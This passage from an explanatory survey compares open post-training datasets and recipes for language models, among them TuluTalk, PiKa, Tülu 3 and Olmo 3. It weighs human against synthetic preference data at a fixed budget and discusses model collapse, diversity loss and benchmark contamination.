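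RDS+ takes some sample questions from the target task, usually dozens to hundreds, and compares the base model's internal representations of them with those of every example in the collection. It then cycles through the questions, selecting the closest match for each in turn. Its lead over random selection is partly due to this information about the test. The method is still useful to a builder who knows what the model is for. Ivison and colleagues also used it to choose a single set of 326,000 examples for all seven tests, and this set outperformed Tülu 2's human-designed mixture of the same size.

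### TuluTalk

*Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) applied a quality filter to two modern SFT datasets, then had to repair the damage the filter caused. Tülu 3's SFT data has about 940,000 examples, 95% of them with a single question and answer, and leans towards maths and code. Hugging Face's SmolTalk has about 1.04 million examples, 70% of them longer conversations. Llama 3.3 70B labelled each example's task and prompt quality. The paper measured answer quality with either a model's rating or a reward score.

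Their first recipe kept only excellent prompts with high-scoring answers. Applied to 100,000 examples from each dataset, it left about 80,000. Requests for information fell to 12% of the mixture, from 25% in Tülu 3's data and 20% in SmolTalk. The second recipe relaxed the quality threshold for neglected tasks and added about 3,000 examples. With Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the GSM8K score from 66.6 to 69.5 and the score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 48.8 to 51.2. The team had particularly wanted to restore instruction following, but Llama's instruction-following score fell slightly.

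On the full datasets, the second recipe produced TuluTalk, which has 808,000 examples. That is 14% fewer than Tülu 3's data and about 23% fewer than SmolTalk, although the paper's abstract gives 14% for both.

| Model trained | Tülu 3's SFT data | SmolTalk | TuluTalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.3 | 51.4 | 51.6 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 35.2 | 35.5 | 35.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 48.7 | 47.6 | 48.9 |

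TuluTalk had the best average on all five models tested, but it beat the better of its two source datasets by only 0.2 to 0.5 points. With so small a margin, it is safer to conclude that the team removed a modest amount of data without loss than that the smaller set was better. UltraMix, the team's filtered mixture of preference pairs, had a larger lead.

### Fewer, harder prompts

*PiKa* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2025) cuts the amount of data much further by making the prompts difficult. GPT-4o wrote a specialist question for each of many invented people, such as doctors and engineers, and then several answers to each question. A reward model picked the best answer. The SFT set has 30,000 examples, a tenth as many as Magpie-Pro, the Magpie set written by Llama 3 70B. GPT-4o rated the difficulty of PiKa's prompts at 7.4 out of 10 on average, compared with 2.7 for Magpie-Pro.

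| Llama 3 8B trained on | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiKa, 30,000 examples | 32.8% | 33.5% | 52.8% |
| Magpie-Pro, 300,000 examples | 24.1% | 23.9% | 47.9% |
| Meta's own post-training | 28.4% | 24.5% | 71.7% |

PiKa and Magpie-Pro differ in more than difficulty. GPT-4o wrote PiKa's answers and also judged the two chat tests, and PiKa's answers averaged about 1,300 tokens. PiKa kept its lead when GPT-5 was the judge, so a bias towards GPT-4o's own style is a less likely explanation, but a bias towards OpenAI models in general could still explain the lead.

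A comparison of 10,000-example subsets of PiKa provides better evidence. The length-corrected win rate rose from 21.9% with easy prompts (average difficulty 2.9) to 24.4% with medium ones (3.6) and 31.0% with expert ones (7.4). Training on 30,000 examples added less than two points to the 31.0%.

The gain didn't extend to every benchmark. PiKa has no maths or code data, and the model trained on it was almost 19 points behind Meta's on GSM8K. On MMLU it scored 62.9%, below the models trained on eight other open datasets. Difficult prompts can replace a lot of ordinary chat data when models are tested on chat, but they don't replace the maths data that Dong and colleagues found so useful.

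### How synthetic data narrows a model

A model asked for a thousand questions about food will probably repeat itself, often by rewording earlier questions in ways a simple text filter won't catch. The answers repeat too, because a single teacher model tends to answer in similar ways. Each additional example from the same source therefore adds less.

Persona prompting is a common remedy for repeated questions. The dataset builder asks the model to imagine a different person each time, since a baker, a food chemist and a restaurant inspector would ask different things about stale bread. For PiKa, Yin and colleagues took personas from Persona Hub, a large collection generated automatically from web text, and used each one only once. The Tülu 3 team also used personas to get new prompts from GPT-4o.

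Yin and colleagues tested a version of PiKa without personas. Its prompts were slightly harder than those in the easy subset, but its length-corrected win rate was only 13.8%, against 21.9%. The uncorrected win rates were nearly equal (15.5% and 15.0%), so only the length-corrected result suggests that personas help. PiKa is also less varied than Magpie-Pro by average embedding distance (0.497 against 0.598), although the paper describes the two as comparable. Although PiKa's personas vary, the same model writes every question and answer.

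Narrowing can get worse when each new model learns from the last one's output. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this as model collapse, in which rare kinds of text disappear first and the output gradually becomes repetitive or wrong. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 answers mentions starch, and that each new model trains only on 1,000 answers sampled from the previous one. The chance that the first sample never mentions starch is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, and in that case no later model has an example to learn from.

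Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that collapse depends on throwing the old data away. If builders keep the human data and add each round of synthetic data to it, the examples about starch remain. In linear regression, where the error can be worked out exactly, replacing the data each time makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds $n$. If the data accumulates, the error relative to the first round is at most

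$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

After ten rounds, the error is at most 1.55 times the original instead of 10 times. This is a convincing reply to the claim that synthetic data must ruin future models, but it assumes that builders keep the human data and continue to train on it. It also doesn't show that the synthetic data improves anything.

Most open post-training datasets come from a single round of distillation from a stronger model, so collapse over repeated rounds isn't their main problem. But even one round can greatly narrow the range of a model's outputs.

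### Variety after preference training

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (January 2026) measured this for summaries in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They had human preferences for summaries of Reddit posts and wanted a model that could also summarise news articles. This is a domain shift: the model's job differs from its training data.

In one solution, a larger model wrote a summary of each news article. This became the chosen answer, and the original human-written summary became the rejected one. To measure variety, Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts and computed one minus their average similarity in meaning. The win rates come from an LLM judge that compared the summaries with human-written ones.

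| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Win rate, Reddit | Win rate, news | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit summaries | 59.6% | 36.1% | 0.46 |
| The same, then DPO on Reddit preferences | 89.9% | 58.1% | 0.24 |
| SFT on human summaries of both kinds | 61.6% | 57.3% | 0.31 |
| SFT and DPO on the larger model's news summaries | 95.8% | 78.5% | 0.07–0.08 |

DPO on Reddit preferences widened the gap between the two domains, but it still improved the news summaries by 22 points. It also roughly halved the variety. The larger model's summaries gave the best win rates but removed most of the remaining variety.

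Some loss of variety is harmless here, since 16 accurate summaries of one article should agree. But the trained model also repeated itself across unrelated articles, starting its summaries of pieces on food trends, a Greek island and football with "The article discusses". About 10% of its summaries followed this template, close to the larger model's rate and far above the 0.2% for human summaries. A judge that sees one article at a time can't detect this repetition, so the win rate stayed high.

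PPO and GRPO, a similar reinforcement learning method, limited the loss of variety, keeping it at 0.22 to 0.25 even with the larger model's preferences, probably because they train on the student's own fresh answers. With SFT, a tenth of the synthetic summaries was enough for the student to learn the larger model's style, and gave about the same news win rate as the full set (83.7% versus 83.4%).

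### Languages and countries

None of the diversity measures above directly counts languages or countries, so a dataset can look varied while serving mostly English speakers. Djuhera and colleagues labelled 95% of Tülu 3's SFT data and 99% of SmolTalk as English, which leaves roughly 47,000 and 10,000 examples, respectively, for all other languages combined. OpenAssistant's volunteers provided better coverage of other languages, at least of Spanish.

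English preference data can also weaken a model's skills in other languages, as it seems to have done with Tülu 2, but the effect isn't always negative. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024), Michael Ryan, William Held and Diyi Yang found that post-training improved models' abilities in several languages. But it also created disparities between dialects of English and in how models reflected opinions from different countries. Adding languages to the dataset wouldn't necessarily fix the disparities between countries, because translating an American annotator's preferences into Swahili doesn't make them representative of Kenyans' preferences.

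Dataset builders could at least balance by language as they do by task type. Djuhera and colleagues balanced TuluTalk by task alone, although they had a language label for almost every example. They found that language had little to do with quality, so adding more non-English examples would not necessarily have lowered their standards.

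## Is a fixed budget better spent on people or on synthetic data?

The main attraction of synthetic data is its price, but comparisons with human data usually ignore this by using equal numbers of examples. In November 2026, Banerjee and colleagues compared the two at equal spending. They trained three base models (Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) on the preference pairs that each budget would buy, using SFT on the chosen answers and then DPO on the pairs. The tasks were helpful conversation and summarising Reddit posts.

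They priced a human-labelled pair at $1.30, and a synthetic pair at about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summarisation.

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summarisation pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

The human pairs came from existing datasets, so $1.30 is an estimate of the cost of collecting similar data again. For the synthetic pairs, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model wrote the prompts, using personas for variety, and then wrote two answers to each. Qwen3 32B compared the two answers 32 times, and the majority vote decided the label.

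Nearly all of the synthetic budget went to those 32 votes. For helpfulness, writing the conversations cost about $16 and judging them cost $1,053. A single vote matched the majority 92% of the time on average, so anyone willing to accept slightly noisier labels could pay about a twentieth of a cent per pair.

### Results by task

Synthetic data gave most of its benefit to helpfulness within the first few hundred dollars. Llama and Qwen then levelled off, while at $1,000 Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest watching for such a rise as a simple warning that more training is doing harm. They think the synthetic data stopped adding new information because one small model wrote all of it.

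NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 comparisons, the best of the human data, barely improved the models at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000 they beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. There was no human helpfulness budget between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data could start to beat synthetic data for Llama and Qwen well below $13,000.

On summarisation, human data never caught up. Llama's best win rate was 72% with synthetic data and 59% with $13,000 of human comparisons from OpenAI's TL;DR dataset. Qwen could already summarise fairly well before training, and small amounts of human data made it worse:

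| Human pairs | Cost | Qwen's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

Someone who spent $1,000 on human labels for this model would have done better to leave it alone.

Splitting a $13,000 budget between human and synthetic data didn't help either. With 95% to 99% of the money spent on human data, models trained on the mix nearly always did worse than those trained on the better single source. The Llama summarisation models trained on mixed data scored 52% to 56%, lower than with either source alone.

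With 95% of the budget spent on human pairs, the helpfulness mixture still had almost seven synthetic pairs for each human one, and at 99% it had 1.3. Synthetic pairs cost about twice as much for summarisation, so the ratios there were about 3.5 and 0.7. The experiment shows that these particular mixtures were poor, but it didn't test adding a few carefully chosen human examples to a cheap synthetic set, which Banerjee and colleagues suggest as future work.

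### Reddit votes are poor labels

Results depended heavily on the choice of human dataset. Models trained on Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) scored below their untrained baseline in all three model families, while those trained on HelpSteer3 improved steadily as the budget grew.

SHP takes two Reddit comments on the same post and treats one as preferred if it got the higher score despite being posted later. The voters weren't asked which comment was more helpful, and people upvote jokes and popular opinions as well as good advice. The comments also read like forum posts, so SFT on them teaches a style poorly suited to a chat assistant. In HelpSteer3, paid annotators follow written guidelines to compare answers from AI assistants.

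Banerjee and colleagues tried to improve SHP by keeping only four question-and-answer forums, one pair per post, and pairs where one comment had more than twice the other's score, but this didn't close the gap. Anthropic's human comparisons reportedly fell between the two datasets. That result is uncertain because, according to the paper's appendix, the team used the comparisons only for testing and as a template.

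### How fair was the comparison?

The biggest problem is that the two kinds of data differed in who wrote the answers as well as who labelled them. A Tülu 3 model from 2024 wrote the synthetic summaries, while people or much weaker models wrote the TL;DR summaries in 2020. Since SFT trains a model to copy the chosen answers, the models trained on synthetic data had better answers to copy. Measuring the value of human labels would require having people and Qwen label the same pairs.

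The synthetic helpfulness data also had an advantage on the test because it was modelled on Anthropic's conversations, including their length, and the test prompts came from the same collection. HelpSteer3's examples are almost six times as long on average. But answer length alone probably doesn't explain why the models trained on synthetic data did well, because they wrote shorter answers than those trained on human data, and LLM judges more often favour long answers.

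The training settings may have put the smallest human datasets at a disadvantage. Every model was trained for two passes over its data in batches of 16, so 307 human pairs gave about 40 updates in each stage, compared with about 4,900 for the synthetic helpfulness pairs at the same price. More passes over the human data might have improved its results.

Two of the researchers checked the judge, gpt-oss-20b, against their own labels on only 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the judge 72% and 76% of the time. On summarisation, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, little better than chance, so their labels are a weak standard for checking the judge. With 50 comparisons, each of these figures has a margin of error of 11 to 14 points.

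Still, the main finding for small budgets is hard to doubt. A 7-billion-parameter base model learns little from a few hundred human comparisons in this setup, and the gap at low budgets appeared in all three model families and in both repeats of each run. The ceiling on synthetic data is much less certain, because a stronger model might have raised it.

### What does a human label cost?

The $1.30 estimate comes from an Anthropic project that spent at least $60,000 on roughly 39,000 to 45,000 conversations in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers. That is a different job from comparing two replies. Banerjee and colleagues tested prices from $1.00 to $1.60, but published prices vary far more:

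- **Hate-speech labels.** *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) paid people about eight cents to label a TikTok comment. GPT-5.2 did it for a tenth of a cent.
- **Checked preference pairs.** Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, estimate $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, with 10 seconds to five minutes of work on each.
- **General annotation.** *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites an estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 per example, compared with $0.001 to $0.01 for a model.
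- **High-quality annotations.** ddkang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimates $60,000 for 600 of them, or $100 each.

At ten cents a pair, the 10,000 HelpSteer3 pairs would cost $1,000, the same as the largest synthetic budget, and human data would be better for helpfulness in two of the three models. But at $100 a pair, they would cost $1 million. Whether to spend a fixed budget on people or synthetic data therefore depends heavily on how hard the examples are to label.

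The price per label also leaves out the cost of managing the work. In Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model*, Lambert recalls buying preference data at Hugging Face on a six-week delivery schedule. The first weeks were for calibration. By the last weeks, when the data should have been improving the model, the team wasn't ready to use it well, but the contract required them to keep collecting it. Buyers also find it increasingly hard to be sure that a contractor's "human" data didn't come from a language model.

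Someone else has already paid for HelpSteer3 and anyone can download it, so an open project can get the $13,000 result for only the cost of computing power. The choice between spending on people and spending on synthetic data applies to data that doesn't exist yet, such as comparisons of the project's own model's answers.

### A model tuned only on human data

In *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset*, Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one version of Lucie-7B, an open French and English model, on 214,512 examples without deliberately synthetic answers. They released it for people who want to avoid other companies' models altogether. They trained another version on about 1.28 million synthetic examples and 106,000 others.

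The mostly synthetic version scored nearly 20 points higher than the human-data version on GSM8K, a school maths test. The two were roughly equal on multilingual tests, even though only about 6% of the synthetic version's data was in French. The synthetic version was worse at finding information in long texts, working reliably up to about 22,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for the human-data version. Gouvert and colleagues suspect that this came from training on far more examples, all of them short.

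This compares two recipes, not two sources of data at equal cost. The synthetic mixture had six times as many examples, including about 200,000 written to teach maths. The other set was only loosely "human data", since more than a third of it came from FLAN's academic tasks with templates added and another fifth was machine translations of Dolly. The result does show that a team can avoid distillation without losing much on multilingual tests, but it would need to find maths data elsewhere.

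### Sending only the difficult comparisons to people

A budget can also pay people to label only the comparisons where a model is likely to be wrong. *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models* (Wang, 2025) describes HyPER, a system that sends each comparison to either a person or an AI labeller. The final dataset combines human and AI labels on one set of answers, so it avoids the difference in writers that complicates the fixed-budget study.

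Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, build on this idea for cases where people want different things. Suppose the AI labeller gives a probability $p$ that a particular person prefers the first answer, and three stronger models give an average probability of $\mu$. If the stronger models are right, the labeller's expected squared error is

$$s = \mu(1-p)^2 + (1-\mu)p^2$$

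If all the models output 0.9, then $s = 0.09$ and a human label would probably add little. If the labeller outputs 0.9 but the stronger models average 0.3, then $s = 0.57$, so a human label for this comparison is a much better use of money. The method also gives extra weight to people whose preferences the labeller predicts badly, and to any group the builder wants to prioritise.

With true labels for 20% of the comparisons, the trained models closed 75% to 86% of the gap in preference prediction between models trained only on AI labels and models trained only on true labels. At Banerjee and colleagues' prices, labelling 10,000 comparisons this way would cost about $2,700 plus the cost of running the three stronger models, instead of $13,000. However, the test used simulated characters with synthetic preferences in place of people. Real people are less consistent, and the stronger models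 may share the labeller's mistakes.

Liu and colleagues provide evidence with real annotators. They trained a reward model on public preference pairs, found human-labelled pairs that it got wrong, and looked for similar pairs in a large unchecked collection. LLM judges then labelled the new pairs, given the most similar human-labelled pairs as examples in their prompt, so the human labels improved many of the LLM labels too.

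After eight rounds, the reward model's average score was 79.0 with human guidance and 74.2 when models did all the filtering. Reversing the labels judged wrong, instead of discarding those pairs, raised the human-guided score to 83.0.

How the annotators worked also mattered. In a separate one-round test starting from 71.0, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and two answers raised the score by 0.4. The gain was 1.1 when annotators also had guidelines for each pair, and 3.2 when they could use search engines and AI assistants as well. Cheap, quick human labels may therefore be worth little more than a model's.

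Liu and colleagues suggest spending half of a $50,000 budget on 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each, and the rest on 500,000 guided model labels at $0.05 each plus several million cheap automatic checks. The labels alone use the whole budget, so the checks would need extra money or fewer model labels. The proportions are still a sensible starting point for a reward model, but nobody has shown that they suit a chat model's SFT data.

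### Adding a little human data

Adding a little human data can help when a task has right answers. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) fine-tuned models for fact-checking and for answering questions about a passage. Replacing 125 of 5,000 synthetic examples with human ones reliably improved the results. They also estimated how many extra synthetic examples would match the gain from 200 human ones. Those 200 would cost $260 at $1.30 each, while the table prices synthetic examples at one cent each.

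| Test | Synthetic examples needed (median estimate) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 237 | $2 |
| ROPES (reading comprehension) | 6,006 | $60 |
| WANLI (whether one statement follows from another) | 16,905 | $169 |
| FairyTaleQA (questions about stories) | 36,901 | $369 |

Human data is cheaper only on the last test, though it would also be cheaper on WANLI if each synthetic example cost two cents. These estimates come from a fitted curve, and Ashok and May warn against taking the largest ones literally. The largest estimates may instead mean that no amount of this synthetic data would match the human examples.

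Experts have a clearer advantage when a model hasn't learned what the right answer should look like. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) wanted a model's answers to follow a framework based on Islamic ethics, theology and law. Seven experts spent about a year testing models and kept only prompts on which at least one model gave an unacceptable answer. They then wrote, edited or approved better answers, and about a fifth of the final answers kept a model's wording unchanged.

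This produced 2,782 SFT examples, which the team added to a general training mixture of 2.94 million. Although the new examples made up about 0.1% of the total, expert judges preferred the resulting model in 51.3% of comparisons and the model trained without them in 14.4%. The rest were ties or cases where both failed. Scores on general tests barely changed. Adding 5,400 expert-based preference pairs brought no further statistically significant gain.

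The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the new model's answers were more than twice as long and longer answers tended to win. The three judges had also led the teams that wrote the data. They all preferred the new model overall, but their agreement on individual prompts was low (a kappa of 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Still, the model could not have learned which framework to follow from any amount of generic synthetic data. Someone had to decide that, and the experts' year of work went into those decisions as well as into writing the text.

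## How close do fully open recipes come to proprietary ones?

Repeating a chat model's post-training requires the prompts, the SFT answers, the preference pairs, the code and settings for each stage, the checks for leaked test questions, and the tests. The Allen Institute for AI published all of these for Tülu 3 in November 2024. At the time, according to *Tülu 3*, none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena had released its post-training data.

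Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pre-training data is private. The Decoder reported in 2025 that Lambert, who led the project, didn't count even the largest Tülu 3 model as fully open source for that reason. But comparing Tülu 3 with Meta's own Llama 3.1 Instruct is unusually informative, because both start from the same base models and differ only in their post-training.

### Tülu 3's SFT data

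The team trained Llama 3.1 on the older Tülu 2 data to see which skills lagged. For each weak skill, they looked for the data mixture that scored best on that skill alone, then combined the mixtures and adjusted the result. They had 23 million candidate prompts, almost all from one synthetic maths collection, and used 939,344.

| Kind of example | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 334,252 | 36% |
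| Code | 142,275 | 15% |
| General chat | 116,872 | 12% |
| Safety and refusals | 110,983 | 12% |
| Academic tasks, science and tables | 104,982 | 11% |
| Multilingual | 100,000 | 11% |
| Precise instructions | 29,980 | 3% |

They kept existing answers from people or leading models. Where a prompt had no answer, or only a weak model's answer, GPT-4o usually wrote a new one, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote solutions to the new Python problems. They left out ShareGPT because its users had never agreed to let anyone train on their chats. For the same reason they cut the ShareGPT prompts from UltraFeedback and didn't use HelpSteer2.

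To check what each part contributed, they removed one at a time and retrained the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Removed | Average of 12 tests | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.1 | – |
| Real chats from WildChat | 58.9 | AlpacaEval fell from 12.4 to 7.5 |
| Persona-based prompts | 58.6 | IFEval fell from 72.8 to 53.6 |
| Maths | 58.2 | GSM8K fell from 76.2 to 64.1 |
| Safety | 58.0 | Safety fell from 93.1 to 74.7 |

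Five runs on the full mixture with different random seeds scored between 59.8 and 60.1, so these drops are larger than the variation between seeds. Each kind of data mainly helped its own skill, so a team that leaves a skill out of its data can't expect the other examples to make up for it.

### Keeping test questions out

The team compared training prompts with test questions by looking for shared runs of eight tokens. A test question counts as leaked if more than half of its tokens lie in runs that it shares with a single training prompt. For example, a 24-word question might appear in the training data with only its fourth word, a number, changed. If each word is one token, the first three words are too few to form a shared run of eight, but the last 20 all lie in shared runs. The overlap is 20/24, or 83%, so the question counts as leaked.

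If a dataset overlapped with more than 2% of the questions in any test, the team dropped the dataset or deleted the matching prompts. NuminaMath-TIR, a popular maths set, lost 11.3% of its examples this way. This check can still miss reworded questions. The team also tried embeddings, which can detect rewording in principle, but found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a question on a similar subject.

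Nobody outside Meta can run this check on Llama 3.1's pre-training text. Checking the post-training data of an open recipe built on Llama 3.1 can therefore show that this data contains no test questions, but not that the finished model was never trained on them.

### Preference pairs from the model itself

Tülu 3's preference data follows UltraFeedback's design, with newer models and GPT-4o as the judge. The main addition is on-policy pairs, in which one answer comes from the Tülu 3 SFT model, which DPO then trains. Off-policy pairs contain only other models' answers. On-policy pairs let DPO correct mistakes the model itself makes. With the same prompts, adding on-policy pairs gave better results than using off-policy pairs alone, although the on-policy set supplied only 19,444 of the 271,409 pairs for the 8B model.

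Another set of about 20,000 pairs trains the model to follow instructions exactly. For example, a prompt might ask for three sentences on why bread goes stale. GPT-4o relaxes the rule, perhaps to five sentences, and an answer to the relaxed prompt becomes the rejected answer to the original one. The rejected answer may be accurate, so the pair isolates the broken rule as the reason for rejection.

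Adding more pairs helped only if they included new prompts. When the team grew UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by combining its existing answers in more ways, the average score barely changed. Their final mixture beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points on the 8B model and 3.3 points on the 70B model. PPO did slightly worse than DPO in their comparison and used about 14 times as much computing time, although they hadn't tuned PPO's reward model.

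### Rewards from checkable answers

Tülu 3's last stage uses neither example answers nor preference pairs. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model answers a question and a program checks the result. The reward is

$$v(x, y) = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and PPO maximises it, minus the usual penalty for drift. Suppose a baker makes 12 trays of 8 rolls and sells 70. An answer that ends in 26 earns 10 and any other earns 0, however clear its explanation. The program doesn't read the working, so a lucky guess earns as much as a sound calculation.

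The dataset for this stage has just 29,946 prompts, each with an answer that a program can check. About half come from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, and the rest are requests with constraints such as a word limit. On the 8B model, RLVR raised GSM8K from 84.3 to 87.6 and MATH from 42.0 to 43.7. Adding a reward model's score to the program's check made the results noisier. When the model drifted further from its starting point, its average over all tests usually fell.

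### Tülu 3 against Llama 3.1 Instruct

The team set aside seven tests and didn't look at them during development. The first and last rows below are the published averages, but the middle row leaves out two of the twelve development tests.

| Tests | Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3 70B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 development tests | 65.1 | 62.9 | 76.2 | 74.1 |
| Without AlpacaEval and safety | 66.1 | 65.6 | 77.7 | 78.0 |
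| 7 held-out tests | 34.2 | 36.4 | 47.2 | 51.3 |

Tülu 3's lead on the development tests comes mostly from AlpacaEval and safety. The two are level on the other ten tests, and Meta's models are ahead on the held-out tests at both sizes. The team chose data, settings and checkpoints by looking at the development tests, which would help on those tests more than on new ones. Random variation is also large at 70B, where changing the seed moved the SFT average by as much as 2.6 points.

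The held-out comparison may be somewhat unfair to Tülu 3. Meta could have used some of those tests in its own development, and nobody outside the company can check. Part of the 70B gap also comes from DeepMind Mathematics, where Tülu 3 often wrote answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, which caused errors in the automatic marking. Without that test, the gap shrinks from 4.1 points to under 3.

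Both developers' models had overfitted to IFEval. The 8B Tülu model scored 82.4 on IFEval but only 24.3 on a new test of the same kind with 52 different constraints, and Llama's score dropped from 80.6 to 26.1. So by late 2024 an open recipe could roughly match Meta's private one on the skills the open recipe targeted, and come within a few points elsewhere.

### Olmo 3

The Allen Institute announced *Olmo 3* on 20 November 2025 and an improved version, Olmo 3.1, on 12 December. This time it published not only the post-training data, called Dolci, but also the pre-training data, a mixture of about six trillion tokens called Dolma 3. Because every stage is public, a researcher can trace a model's reasoning back to its training data.

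Three kinds of model are built on the same base models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. Instruct answers directly and is trained on chat and software tool use, with preference pairs that discourage long answers. Think writes a reasoning trace before its answer. RL-Zero is trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or preference data. The team built RL-Zero because researchers had been testing such methods on base models with private training data, and even meaningless rewards raised some of those models' scores, apparently because their training data included the test questions.

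Both chat versions go through SFT, DPO and RLVR. For the 7B Think model, the SFT set has about 2.27 million examples, a third of which are repeated solutions to maths problems from OpenThoughts. Alibaba's QwQ-32B generated the traces for maths, code and precise instructions, and DeepSeek R1 generated those for chat and safety. The team used programs to run the code and check the constraints, and deleted answers that failed.

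The preference stage has 200,000 prompts with delta pairs, which pit a strong model's answer against a weak one's. The reinforcement learning stage has roughly 100,000 prompts in maths, code, precise instructions and chat. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and answer $i$ gets the weight

$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $G$ is the number of answers. If two of eight answers are right and a right answer earns 1, the mean is 0.25. Training pushes the right answers up with weight 0.75 and the wrong ones down with weight 0.25. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. A builder therefore needs prompts that the model can solve only some of the time, and that difficulty changes as the model improves.

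*Olmo 3* gives scores for the 32B Think model after each stage. The last column shows scores for Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model whose training data is private.

| Test | SFT | After DPO | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3.1 | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| ZebraLogic (puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 88.3 |
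| IFBench (constraints) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| GPQA (expert science) | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 75.6 |

Olmo 3.1 is Olmo 3 with about three times as many reinforcement learning steps. It leads Qwen 3 on eight of the 17 tests in the full comparison and trails on nine. Its average is 1.6 points higher, but only because it leads by 31 points on IFBench, which tests a skill that about 30% of its reinforcement learning prompts train. On the other 16 tests, its average is 0.3 points lower.

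That is close to parity with an open-weight model of the same size, and Olmo 3 had trained on about a sixth as many tokens. But the result came eight months after Qwen 3's release in April 2025. By December, Qwen 3 VL 32B, a newer Alibaba model, scored 96.1 on ZebraLogic and 80.9 on AlpacaEval. The 7B Olmo was much weaker on knowledge than Qwen 3 8B, scoring 77.8 against 85.4 on MMLU. The Olmo team thinks this is mainly because Alibaba distilled its smaller models from its largest one.

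The original 32B Think model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 NVIDIA H100 processors, which would cost roughly $2.75 million to rent for that long. Post-training took nine of those days. Anyone can inspect the published recipe, but few academic groups could afford to run it from the start.

### What chat data still does

Reasoning traces and checkable rewards have taken over much of the role that ordinary chat examples had in 2023, but models trained mainly on them make poor assistants. The Olmo team tested three other 7B models whose makers had focused on distilled reasoning. One of them, OpenThinker3, was trained on the OpenThoughts traces with SFT alone.

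| Model | AIME 2025 | IFEval | AlpacaEval | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 64.6 | 88.2 | 52.1 | 70.7 |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 57.2 | 51.7 | 24.0 | 31.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 40.2 | 59.6 | 7.7 | 54.0 |
| NVIDIA's OpenReasoning Nemotron 7B | 73.1 | 42.5 | 8.6 | 30.3 |

NVIDIA's model is the best of the four at competition maths and close to the worst at everything else in the table. The base models differ, so the data can't explain every gap, but the Olmo team's experiments suggest it explains some of them. When they added WildChat and OpenAssistant prompts to a small reasoning mixture, AlpacaEval rose from 19.0 to 38.5 and MATH barely changed.

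Preference data also prepares a model for reinforcement learning. The Olmo 3 team got larger gains from reinforcement learning after DPO than directly after SFT. The Tülu 3 team had found something similar on GSM8K, where training from a weaker SFT model eventually reached the same rewards but usually led to lower test scores. DPO gave the Olmo 3 32B Think model 9.5 points on AlpacaEval, but the longer reinforcement learning run in Olmo 3.1 erased that gain, perhaps because a program that checks sums doesn't measure whether an answer is pleasant to read.

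The older datasets are now used mostly for their prompts. OpenAssistant supplies about 6,800 prompts to the 7B Think model's SFT data, and UltraFeedback supplies 32,778 to its preference data. DeepSeek R1 generated new answers to the OpenAssistant prompts, which replaced the volunteers' replies.

### Distillation on the student's own answers

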